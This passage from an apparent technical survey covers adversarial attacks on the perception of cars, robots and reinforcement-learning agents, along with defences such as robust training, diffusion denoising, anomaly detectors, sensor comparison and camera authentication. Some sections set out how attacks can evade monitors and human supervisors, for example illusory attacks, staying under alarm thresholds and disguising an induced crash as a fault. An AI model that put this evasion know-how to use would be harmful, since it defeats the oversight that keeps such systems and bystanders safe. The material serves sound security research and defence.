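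Only two combinations succeeded, or 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% when the attacks were transferred to other networks. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. One of them used Eykholt's method, which had a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%. None of the attacks hid a speed limit sign. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

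Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason. They showed each of four cars a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where it had been. Three of the cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, whereas a false sign has to be recognised only once.

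Suppose the approach to a sign has m moments at which the car can memorise it, and the attack succeeds at moment j with probability f_j. If these successes are independent, the probabilities for the whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

With five moments and a 50% chance at each, hiding a sign succeeds about 3% of the time and faking one about 97%.

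The researchers used this model to reassess the three hiding attacks on detectors whose weights the attacker knew. They printed the altered stop signs, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and calculated the results for speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour.

| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
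| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Memory cannot explain every failed attack on the commercial cars, because the one car without it recognised the stop sign in all 18 attacked runs. The car that missed the sign in two combinations has such a memory. The attacks are at least as likely to have failed because they transferred poorly from the public detectors to the manufacturers' networks.

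The low speed may also have made the sign harder to hide. If a car can see a sign from 50 metres away, it has about 22 seconds to recognise it at 5 miles per hour, but fewer than four at 30. If the car has one chance each second to memorise the sign, and the attack has a 90% chance of preventing it each time, the sign would stay hidden on about 9% of slow approaches and two thirds of fast ones.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They added up the shares of five brands, one of which they did not test, and assumed that each brand uses the same system in all its models.

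The tests also measured only whether the sign appeared on the driver's display, so a successful attack did not show that the car would run a stop sign. The researchers tried only attacks that hide signs on the four cars, although false signs would probably work better according to their model. They list an earlier test of false signs on a commercial car, but it covered only one Tesla model.

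## Why an intruder would make subtle changes, and whether anyone would notice

Someone who has installed malware in a robot's image software, or broken into its radio link, already has a lot of control before changing a single pixel. This leads to an obvious objection to research on small perturbations:

1. To change images digitally, an attacker needs write access to the image stream.
2. An attacker with that access could also replace whole frames, stop the robot or send it false commands.
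3. All of these are easier than calculating a perturbation, and attackers choose the easiest method that works.
4. Small, carefully calculated changes are therefore an unlikely threat.

### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made a similar argument about machine-learning systems in general. Well over fifty papers on defences assumed that an attacker is given a random input, such as a photograph, and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations in which an attacker would have to follow this rule, and sorted attackers by what they are free to submit.

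| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given image, with changes that nobody can see | None found |
| Content-preserving | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that has to fool a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
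| Content-constrained | Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained | Anything at all | A fake face for unlocking a stolen phone |

People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind odd cropping or a border, so the pirate can make large changes. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Drivers who want to avoid speeding tickets gain little from a number plate that only a computer misreads, because a person may review the photograph. A spray that makes the plate unreadable in photographs would stop both the computer and the reviewer from reading it.

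Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less visible change may be easier to deny, or may work for longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who cannot make the change invisible can still use a visible one.

### What attackers are known to do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector's results were uncertain for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

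They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings were secret. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. By comparison, Xiao and colleagues' most query-efficient gradient estimate took about 1,230 queries for one camera frame.

This is reasonable evidence about phishing, but much weaker evidence about robots. A phisher can put up hundreds of pages and lose almost nothing if most of them fail, while an attacker who wants a particular car to crash may get only one attempt. In 2022 there were few robots with learned policies to attack. If a subtle attack did succeed, people might record it as an unexplained software error. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

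Later papers on other security systems repeat the point. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says gradient attacks are impractical against programs that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can neither see the model's gradients nor query it. But an attacker can search for a harmful change without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. So the lack of known gradient attacks doesn't rule out other kinds of calculated change.

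### When the images are the only way in

The claim that an intruder could simply send commands is true of many robots, including those that run ROS 2 without its security features, but it is less convincing for a robot with better security. If the camera program has permission only to publish images, an intruder who takes over that program cannot send commands to the motors. The same applies to someone who tampers with a camera before it is installed.

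A robot may also check its commands separately. For example, a controller might refuse to accelerate when the camera shows an obstacle ahead. That check would block a false command, but a false image could get past it, as happened in Zhou's tests when the emergency brake used the same altered images.

These are good reasons to attack the images, but they don't explain why the change should be small. An intruder who controls only the camera program can still paste in a picture of an empty road. That takes no knowledge of the policy's weights, and may also keep the emergency brake from triggering.

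Small changes leave the real video underneath, so the picture still turns when the robot turns, the shadows are right and passers-by move normally. An attacker who replaces the scene has to fake all of this. A recording of an empty corridor, for example, stops being convincing as soon as the robot drives faster or slower than the camera moved in the recording. This advantage of small changes matters only if a person or a program checks the video, or is likely to check it later.

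### A delivery robot with a remote supervisor

Suppose a delivery robot drives along pavements while a supervisor in an office watches video from ten such robots. If the intruder changes only the policy's input, the supervisor still sees the real street. The supervisor can't see the perturbation, however large it is, and might notice only that the robot is heading for the road. The supervisor can watch each robot for about six seconds per minute, so a short attack may go unseen.

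If the supervisor and the policy receive the same altered video, the attacker has to be more careful, because a frozen or black picture would probably make the supervisor stop the robot. But the supervisor has no unaltered copy to compare it with, so the video only has to look genuine. Gilmer and colleagues call this a non-suspicious input, as distinct from an indistinguishable one. The supervisor might accept slight blur, compression marks or a dirty-looking lens, but probably not the large square patches that Yin and colleagues used to steer a robot.

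### A car that records its video

An attacker has the strongest reason to make small changes when the car keeps a video log. Suppose the car hits a stationary lorry, and investigators examine the images that its network received. If the attacker had pasted in an empty road, the recording would show no lorry, and tampering would be the obvious explanation. If the attacker had changed pixels by at most four brightness levels, as Zhou and colleagues did, the recording would show the lorry clearly. Investigators might conclude that the network had failed to recognise it, which also happens without an attack.

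Investigators could still find signs of tampering. They could run the recorded images through the same network, then change them slightly and run them again. If the network detected the lorry after almost any small change, they would have reason to suspect a calculated pattern. If compression in the log had removed the pattern, the network might recognise the lorry straight away, and investigators would have to explain why it had failed on the road. If the car stored both the network's input and the frames directly from the camera, before the malware changed them, investigators could compare the two versions.

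An attacker could try to delete the log, but a missing log after a crash is also suspicious. A small perturbation is therefore most useful to someone who wants an accident to look like a fault and does not expect a very thorough investigation.

### A game-playing agent that nobody watches

If an agent plays Atari games on a server and nobody watches the screen, the attacker has no reason to make the changes subtle. Replacing every frame with noise or stopping the program would ruin the agent's score. At most, an automatic check might detect a sudden fall in the score, and a small perturbation that caused the same fall would trigger it too.

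Much of the evidence on small perturbations nevertheless comes from games like these. The experiments are a good way to measure how sensitive a policy is, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are reasons unrelated to security for studying small perturbations. But a result at ε = 0.001 in Pong isn't evidence that an attacker would want to stay within that bound.

### Changing the road instead

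Xiao and colleagues also doubt that defending against observation attacks should come first. They consider these attacks important, but call changes to the environment's dynamics the more realistic risk, because an attacker can change the state of a road without access to the vehicle's software.

Their experiments give this ranking only limited support. They trained an attacking program to find changes in dynamics that would bring the victim as close as possible to a chosen failure, such as leaving the road. For the simulated body Hopper, the trained program ended 0.0017 from the target state, compared with 1.89 for a random search. In TORCS, it did only slightly better than the random search, with distances of 22.75 and 25.02 respectively.

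The changes would also be hard to make physically. For Hopper, the program set the masses and inertias of the body parts, which would require physical access to a real robot. In TORCS, it set ten numbers for friction and bumps, each within 10% of its normal value. Pouring oil on a road would make it slippery, but a person could not control the friction that precisely. As before, an intruder would have an easier method, since someone who can work on the road unnoticed could leave an obstacle on it.

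Later hardware experiments make the choice less clear, because radio interference and light can alter a camera's images without any access to software. The reason Xiao and colleagues gave therefore no longer fully separates the two kinds of attack. However, the attacks by Zhou, Yin and Fan, which changed how real vehicles or robots moved, were all inserted digitally and assumed the necessary access. Attacks that need no access can also fail, as when Wang and colleagues put altered traffic signs in front of commercial cars and only two of 30 combinations worked. Xiao's ranking is a sensible judgement about access, but it doesn't compare how often the attacks would succeed.

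### Small changes that add up

The bound ε limits how much each pixel in a frame can change, but this is only a rough guide to what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel. Hardly anyone would notice, even though pixels at sharp edges can change by a hundred levels or more.

The bound also doesn't limit how the changes vary over time. FGSM calculates a new pattern for every frame, so a pixel that is two levels too bright in one frame may be two levels too dark in the next. When the camera faces a plain wall, this produces a faint flicker. A universal perturbation doesn't flicker, but it stays in place while the scene moves behind it, like dirt on a window. Averaging many frames can reveal it. Suppose a pixel's brightness normally varies by about 50 levels as the car drives. Over 10,000 independent frames, the average would vary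 by only 50/√10,000, or half a level, so a fixed pattern of two levels would stand out. Recording 10,000 frames takes less than six minutes at 30 frames per second, but neighbouring frames are so similar that a real test would need longer.

A monitoring program can add up other kinds of evidence in the same way. Suppose it gives each frame an anomaly score, and an attack raises each score by a fifth of its normal standard deviation. That rise is too small to identify any single attacked frame. Over 900 frames, or 30 seconds, the rises add up to 180 standard deviations. If the scores vary independently, the random variation in the total is only about √900, or 30, standard deviations, so the attack moves the total six times as far as chance typically would.

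### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, asked how an attacker could avoid this kind of detection. An illusory attack is an observation attack whose false sequence of observations is designed to be statistically hard to tell from a true one. The attacker limits how unusual the whole sequence is, instead of only the change at each moment.

Let τ be a sequence of observations and actions. Its probability is ρ(τ) without an attack and ρ_ν(τ) under the attack ν. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how different the two distributions are:

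$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \rho}\left[\ln \frac{\rho(\tau)}{\rho_\nu(\tau)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when each sequence is as likely with the attack as without it, and positive otherwise. The attacker looks for the ν that minimizes the agent's expected return while keeping the divergence at or below a limit κ. (Franzmeyer and colleagues call this limit ε, but it is unrelated to the bound on pixel changes.) If the divergence is zero, the attack is a perfect illusory attack, and no statistical test on the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

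Franzmeyer and colleagues explain this with a task that has two starting situations and one decision. In a similar example, a robot comes to a gate that is open one third of the time and shut otherwise. It earns one point if it drives through an open gate or takes a detour around a shut one, and the run then ends.

An attacker who always shows the opposite of the gate's true state makes every choice wrong, but the robot then sees an open gate in two thirds of its runs instead of the usual one third. A perfect illusory attack keeps this share at one third. The attacker always shows an open gate as shut, but shows a shut gate as open only half of the time and otherwise leaves the image alone.

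| | No attack | Always show the opposite | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the robot sees an open gate | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Runs in which it chooses correctly | all | none | 1/3 |
| Divergence from normal observations | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |

The attack that always shows the opposite makes the robot twice as likely to see an open gate, so each open gate it sees doubles the odds that someone is interfering, and each shut gate halves them. In 20 attacked runs, the robot would see about 13 open gates and seven shut ones, which multiplies the odds by roughly 100. Under the perfect attack, the odds have no tendency to rise or fall. To achieve this, the attacker must let the robot choose correctly a third of the time.

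The attack is perfect only if the attacker controls every source of information the robot has. In one third of the runs, the robot sees an open gate and drives into a shut one. A contact sensor outside the attacker's control would detect the collision at once, and a person standing nearby would see it. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that, during use, the agent gets no trustworthy reward signal that could reveal the attack.

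### Tests with automatic detectors

In tasks with many steps, the false observations also have to change in ways that fit the agent's actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues achieved this by starting with a mirror image of the true state. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart left and right to balance a pole. If the real pole leans left, the agent sees one that leans right. The attacking program then calculates how this imaginary pole would react to each push, so the agent balances the imaginary pole while the real one falls over.

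They also trained attackers by reinforcement learning to find illusory attacks that are only approximately undetectable. They compared these with an ordinary attack, also trained by reinforcement learning, that limits the size of each change but not its effect on the sequence. A detector predicted the agent's next observation and added up the errors over time. The researchers set it to raise a false alarm in about 3% of episodes without an attack.

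The table gives the agent's average return and, in brackets, the share of episodes that the detector flagged. The researchers scaled the largest value to 1 and measured the size of each change across all the values in an observation. The ordinary and learned attacks could change each observation by up to 0.2, and the perfect attack by up to 1.

| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
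|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Even when changes were limited to 0.05 instead of 0.2, the detector flagged the ordinary attack in 76% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task. The illusory attacks did less damage than the ordinary ones in every task, and the perfect attack on Hopper reduced the agent's return by less than a third.

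The 0% result for HalfCheetah is itself suspicious, because normal behaviour would have caused about 31 false alarms in the 1,000 episodes that Franzmeyer and colleagues ran for each result. The attacked episodes were apparently more regular than normal ones, perhaps because the training penalised every departure from the predicted next observation. A defender who also looked for episodes that were too regular might have detected the attack.

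### Tests with people

Ten university students who knew nothing about the study beforehand watched short videos of CartPole and Pendulum. They first saw each system working normally, then judged whether each later video showed the same system. They found videos of the learned illusory attack hardly more suspicious than normal ones.

| Video | Judged different, Pendulum | Judged different, CartPole |
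|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Learned illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% |
| Ordinary attack | 96.3% | 66.7% |

The study collected only about a hundred judgements of illusory videos, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The CartPole videos were only ten frames long, and the students misjudged about a third of the normal ones. A trained operator who watches the same robot every day might do better. The experiment does show that people can easily notice an ordinary attack when it makes objects move in impossible ways.

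### What the attacker has to know

Franzmeyer's attacker needs to know how the environment normally changes after each action, and in the experiments it had the simulator's own rules. The attacker also has to follow the agent's actions as they happen, because the false observations must respond to them. To train the learned version, the attacker needs to run the victim's policy many times, which took 10 to 20 hours per task. The perfect version needs no training, but in these four tasks it relied on each starting state being as likely as its mirror image, which isn't true of a street.

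The observations were also short lists of at most 17 numbers. For a robot with a camera, the attacker would have to generate, at 30 frames per second, a complete false view that changes correctly as the robot moves. A learned world model might be able to do this in a familiar corridor, but a busy street would be much harder. Malware confined to the camera program might not have access to the robot's commands, and would then have to estimate the robot's movement from the real video.

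Such a video would differ from the real one by far more than the usual values of ε. An attacker trying to deceive a monitor that checks for consistency over time may therefore be better off replacing whole frames than adding a faint pattern. The false video would also have to match the real one when it begins, because a sudden jump between scenes would be easy to detect.

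## Defences and the routes each one covers

Defenders can train a policy to tolerate false pixels, run a detector to find them, or use cryptography to prove that nobody has changed an image. A trained policy tolerates only limited changes, and a detector can miss changes that look plausible. A cryptographic proof covers only changes made between the device that creates the proof and the device that checks it.

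### A model of the worst observation

In a partially observable Markov decision process, observation errors are random. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead let an attacker choose the most harmful error, and called this model a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the world is in state s, the attacker ν shows the agent ν(s), which must come from a permitted set B(s). For images, B(s) usually contains every image that differs from the true one by at most ε at each pixel. The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the action takes effect in s.

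The defender looks for the policy that does best against its own worst attacker:

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \tilde{V}_{\pi\circ\nu}(s), \qquad \tilde{V}_{\pi\circ\nu}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi\circ\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k+1} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big]$$

For a fixed policy, the return under the worst attack satisfies

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big]$$

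where p(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R is the reward. Starting from any guess for Ṽ and applying this formula repeatedly leads to the correct values, so in a small task a defender can calculate exactly how much harm an attacker could do.

Finding the best policy is harder, and sometimes no policy is best. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example that amounts to three rooms in a circle. The agent can stay or move to the next room, and it earns a point for leaving room 1 or for staying in room 2 or 3. The attacker can make any room look like any other. With γ = 0.99, the returns under the worst attack are:

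| Policy | Start in room 1 | Start in room 2 | Start in room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave room 1, stay in rooms 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attack, the policy in the first row earns 100 from every room. To guarantee 100 from room 2 under attack, the agent has to stay put whatever the image shows, but then it never leaves room 1 if it starts there. The attacker can't reduce the reward of the other three policies because they ignore the image. A driving agent can't ignore its camera, so robust training has to make it less sensitive to small changes in the image while keeping it responsive to the road.

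### Training against the worst image

Zhang and colleagues proved that an attack can do only limited damage if the policy behaves almost the same on the true image and on every permitted false one:

$$\max_s \big\{V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big\} \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

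Here V_π is the return without an attack, ν\* is the worst attacker, and D_TV is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. The guarantee is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, although the agent can lose at most 100. The formula is therefore informative only if no permitted image shifts the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point. It is more useful as a reason to penalise such shifts during training.

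A penalty of this kind is called a regulariser. For a deep Q-network, it depends on m(s), the smallest lead that the preferred action has over the next best one on any permitted image:

$$m(s) = \min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \Big[Q(\hat{s},a^*) - \max_{a\neq a^*} Q(\hat{s},a)\Big], \qquad \text{penalty} = -\sum_s \min\{m(s),\, c\}$$

Here a\* is the agent's preferred action on the true image, and the lead is negative if another action has a higher estimate. Suppose the agent estimates 5.0 for braking and 4.6 for steering, but the worst permitted image changes the estimates to 4.8 and 5.0. The penalty is then 0.2. Training pushes the weights towards values that keep braking ahead by at least the margin c.

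Zhang and colleagues looked for the worst image in two ways. The first, an iterated gradient attack, is straightforward but may miss it. The second, convex relaxation, calculates outer limits for the network's estimates over all permitted images. In a simple version, if a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ and each input can change by at most 0.004, its output can change by at most 0.012. The program carries these ranges through every layer. If the lower limit for braking is above the upper limit for every other action, the decision to brake is certified, meaning that no permitted change to the image can alter it.

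The table shows average scores in three Atari games, first without an attack and then under a ten-step gradient attack. The bound was 1/255, or one brightness level.

| Training method | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21 → −21 | 34.0 → 0 | 1,308 → 56 |
| Attack on half of the training frames | 10.1 → −21 | 25.4 → 0 | 1,126 → 9 |
| Regulariser with gradient attack | 21 → 21 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 1,245 → 1,006 |
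| Regulariser with outer limits | 21 → 21 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

The regulariser with outer limits did not reduce the ordinary score in Pong, but reduced it by about 12% in Freeway and about 6% in BankHeist. It certified every decision in Pong and Freeway and 98.4% in BankHeist. In a fourth game, RoadRunner, it certified only 47.5%, although the tested attacks did not lower the score. The outer limits overestimate what an attacker can do, so a missing certificate doesn't mean that a successful attack exists.

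An agent can also use certificates during an attack. It receives only the altered image, but if the attack changed the image by at most ε, the true image is within ε of the altered one. If every image in that range leads to braking, the agent would have braked on the true image too. However, a bound of one brightness level is much smaller than the changes in most attacks on robots and cars. Zhou's patch used four levels, the 2019 driving experiments up to 25, and Yin's patches 64.

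Robust training doesn't always reduce ordinary performance. In Humanoid, a simulated walking task without images, the regulariser raised the average score from 5,271 to 6,624 without an attack, and from 884 to 6,074 under the strongest attack tested. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robust objective can help in tasks that are hard to learn. Scores vary a lot between training runs, but the researchers repeated the training at least 15 times per task and found that most of the robust agents held up better under attack.

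### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the agent practises on attacked observations. The simple version in the table did badly, especially in the walking tasks. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training steps in Hopper, the agent's score without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174, apparently because it never learned the task properly.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposes training the attacker and the policy in turns. The attacker first learns to lower the current policy's reward, then the policy learns to cope with that attacker, and the process repeats. The learned attacker is stronger than a fixed attack, but the method requires training two networks. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, such methods take a lot of computation and do not scale to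 agents that work from images.

Schott and colleagues also describe changes to the network itself. A recurrent policy, which keeps a memory of earlier observations, depends less on any single frame, but it gives little protection when an attacker changes every frame. Defensive distillation trains a second network to copy the first one's action probabilities, which smooths its responses. Strong gradient attacks and black-box attacks still defeat it. A safety shield replaces dangerous actions with safe ones, but if it uses the same false image to identify danger, it will allow the wrong action.

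### Restoring the image

Another approach tries to clean up the policy's images rather than change the policy. A diffusion model can remove an attacker's pattern the same way it removes noise when generating an image. The defences DMBP and DP-DQN give the diffusion model a few earlier observations so that it can estimate what the current frame should look like. DP-DQN also uses a policy trained to act cautiously in case that estimate is wrong.

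DP-DQN works well against bounded noise. In Freeway, it scored 30.0 under a gradient attack limited to one brightness level and 29.0 when the limit was 15. An ordinary agent scored 34.1 without an attack. Since DP-DQN's score hardly depended on the size of the perturbation, some of the gap between the two agents may come from the defence itself.

The same 2025 paper presents SHIFT, an attack designed to defeat this defence. SHIFT also uses a diffusion model, but to generate realistic false frames that lead the policy to a bad action. SHIFT-O keeps most of the real scene but changes important details, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. SHIFT-I shows the agent an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crossing. The table gives scores in Freeway and in AirSim, a driving simulator, when the attacker could alter every frame. SA-DQN is the agent trained with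 Zhang's regulariser.

| Defence | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Without an attack, the undefended agent scored 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in AirSim. Diffusion preserved about half of the AirSim score when the attacker changed parts of the scene, but almost none of it when the whole drive was imaginary. Each figure is an average of only ten runs, and DMBP's result of 20.8 had a standard deviation of 12.0. Even so, scores fell a lot under SHIFT-I with every defence.

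Neither a certificate nor noise removal protects against this kind of attack. A picture of an empty crossing is far outside the set of images the certificate covers for a picture with a pedestrian, and it contains no noise to remove. The policy drives on, which is the correct response to an empty crossing.

The attacker in SHIFT has access to the true state at every moment, the policy, all its defences and an unaltered copy of the environment for training. Malware on the robot's computer could get close to this level of access, but someone with a radio transmitter could not. The tests were in simulation.

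### Detecting a false frame

A detector can predict each frame from the previous ones and raise an alarm if the frame it receives is very different. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves less than 5 centimetres between frames at 30 frames per second, so if SHIFT-O removes a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago, the detector could flag the sudden disappearance. An attacker who knows about the detector could start the attack earlier so that the pedestrian never appears.

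A detector can also check whether a single image looks normal. An autoencoder trained on normal images reconstructs unusual ones less accurately. In Freeway, images under a gradient attack with a bound of 15 levels had an average reconstruction error of 4.36, compared with about 1.0 for SHIFT. But SHIFT uses an autoencoder to make its images look normal, so its low error is unsurprising. A detector that the attacker had not used might do better.

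Detection becomes more useful when the robot has something to put in place of the false observation. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, combined a detector with a denoiser. Both are recurrent autoencoders, so they use the sequence of observations as well as the latest one. The detector raises an alarm when any number in its reconstruction o′ differs too much from the observation o:

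$$\|o_t - o'_t\|_\infty > C$$

The denoiser then estimates the true observation, and the policy uses this estimate instead. Xiong and colleagues trained the denoiser by recording normal behaviour and adding attacks to the recordings afterwards, so a robot doesn't have to fall over repeatedly to produce training data.

In tests on five simulated bodies with two policies each, the method kept 91% to 100% of the ordinary reward. One attack reduced a HalfCheetah policy's reward to 1,017, while the defended policy earned 8,174. The protection was weaker in other cases. One defended policy for Ant, a four-legged body, earned 5,538 without an attack but only 1,042 under the attack that harmed it most.

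Without an attack, the detector was right at least 95% of the time. At 30 observations per second, a 5% error rate would cause 1.5 false alarms a second. This would be unacceptable if every alarm stopped the robot, but here a false alarm only replaces a good observation with a slightly less accurate one.

Xiong and colleagues also compared their detection and denoising method with training the attacker and policy alternately. Without an attack, PPO policies defended by Xiong's method did better in four of the five tasks, for example scoring 7,634 against 6,294 in HalfCheetah. Under the worst of four attacks, Xiong's method did better in five of ten comparisons. The two methods therefore protect about equally well, but Xiong's leaves the original policy unchanged.

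An attacker who knows about the defence can calculate a perturbation that misleads the denoiser and policy together while keeping the detector's error below the threshold. In the worst case, this reduced the defended reward by a further 28%, but in other cases the reward rose, once by 63%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, because they can always use the original attack. The increases therefore suggest that the search did not find the strongest attack, and 28% is not a reliable upper limit. The observations were lists of 11 to 376 numbers, so the results do not show how well the method would work on camera images.

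Detectors that add up evidence over many frames face the same difficulty, since an illusory attack can make the whole sequence look normal.

### Comparing sensors

To deceive a robot with several sensors, an attacker has to make the sensors' readings agree. Suppose a car estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead with a camera, whose typical error is 2 metres, and a radar, whose typical error is 0.5 metres. If the errors are independent, the two estimates typically differ by √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.1 metres. On the road, Zhou's attack raised the camera's estimate by an average of 15.3 metres, about seven times that difference, so the disagreement would be obvious.

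An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can stay below it. If the alarm requires a difference of 6 metres, the attacker can still add several metres to the distance, which does less harm but may matter at high speed. The attacker can also choose a target that only the camera can check, such as a speed limit or the colour of a traffic light, since radar can't detect either.

Comparing images from two cameras reveals interference that affects only one of them. But it doesn't help against a sticker on a sign, which both cameras see, or malware that handles the images from both cameras. The sensors need to be different enough to fail in different ways, and their data should take separate routes to the computer.

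With two sensors, the robot can tell that one is wrong but not which. A third allows a majority vote if the attacker controls only one. The robot also has to compare the sensors early. In Zhou's simulated drives, even an emergency brake with its own unaltered camera often intervened too late. Comparing sensors would expose an imaginary drive like SHIFT-I if the robot received even one true observation before the accident.

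### Authenticating images at the sensor

Source authentication applies the tags and frame numbers used on a radio link at or near the sensor. Many cameras inside phones, cars and robots send raw images to the processor over a connection called CSI-2. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) points out that standard CSI-2 has neither encryption nor authentication. Someone with physical access can replace the camera with a commercially available converter and feed in any video, which the processor accepts as coming from the sensor.

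With authentication, the exchange works as follows:

1. When the camera starts, the sensor proves its identity with a certificate or a secret key stored in advance. The sensor and processor then agree on a key K for the session.
2. The sensor numbers each frame and uses K to calculate a tag that covers both the frame and its number.
3. The processor rejects any frame with a wrong tag or an old number.
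4. If no valid frame arrives in time, the processor treats the camera as unavailable.

A message authentication code requires the processor to hold the same key as the sensor, so the processor could also produce valid tags. This is usually good enough for deciding whether to trust the next frame, but an investigator could not be sure that a recorded frame came from the sensor. A digital signature solves this problem because the sensor signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

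Apple Reference Image, a system for proving that iPhone photographs are genuine, uses such a signature. According to *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026), the sensor creates its own key pair during manufacture and signs the raw frame together with a digest of its timestamp and other data. The ISP then changes almost every pixel, so the signature no longer matches the finished picture. Apple therefore sends the signed raw frame to its cloud, where approved software checks it, produces the photograph and obtains a new signature. A robot that has 33 milliseconds per frame would need to do this on board. Jang proposes a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the main operating system cannot access.

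Attestation is a cryptographic proof of which program is running, but it doesn't prove that the program behaves well. Husain and Nguyen built a simplified model of Apple's cloud with two approved programs. Both passed the same checks and returned identical files for 27 photographs, but one secretly kept enough information to reconstruct a small version of each photograph. They were studying privacy and do not claim that Apple does this. Likewise, if a robot's manufacturer approves an update with hidden code that alters images, attestation confirms only that the robot is running the approved update.

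Signatures also depend on the key staying secret. Jang reports that the security company ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from Canon and Nikon cameras. An attacker with such a key can sign any picture.

### The MIPI specifications and their use

The MIPI Alliance, the industry body behind CSI-2, has published four specifications for authenticating cameras, which its *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes. One defines how to protect the image data, another how the components prove their identity and agree on keys, and a third a common set of security options. The fourth protects the commands sent to the sensor, because an attacker who could change the exposure might turn the picture white, and the sensor would still attach a valid authentication tag.

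The framework protects images from the sensor chip to the processor chip, even if they pass through other components on the way. Manufacturers can choose a simpler method that only checks the images for changes or, for sensors with suitable hardware, a faster one that can also encrypt them. They can also choose to protect the whole frame, selected parts or nothing. A car whose sensor supports the framework therefore may not check every pixel.

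MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* dates the current specification for image data to April 2024. It lists a frame counter, an error check and a timeout as safety functions, which detect accidental loss or duplication. To stop a deliberate replay, the authentication tag must also cover a counter, as in Jang's design. The specifications are available only to members, so outsiders can't easily check the details.

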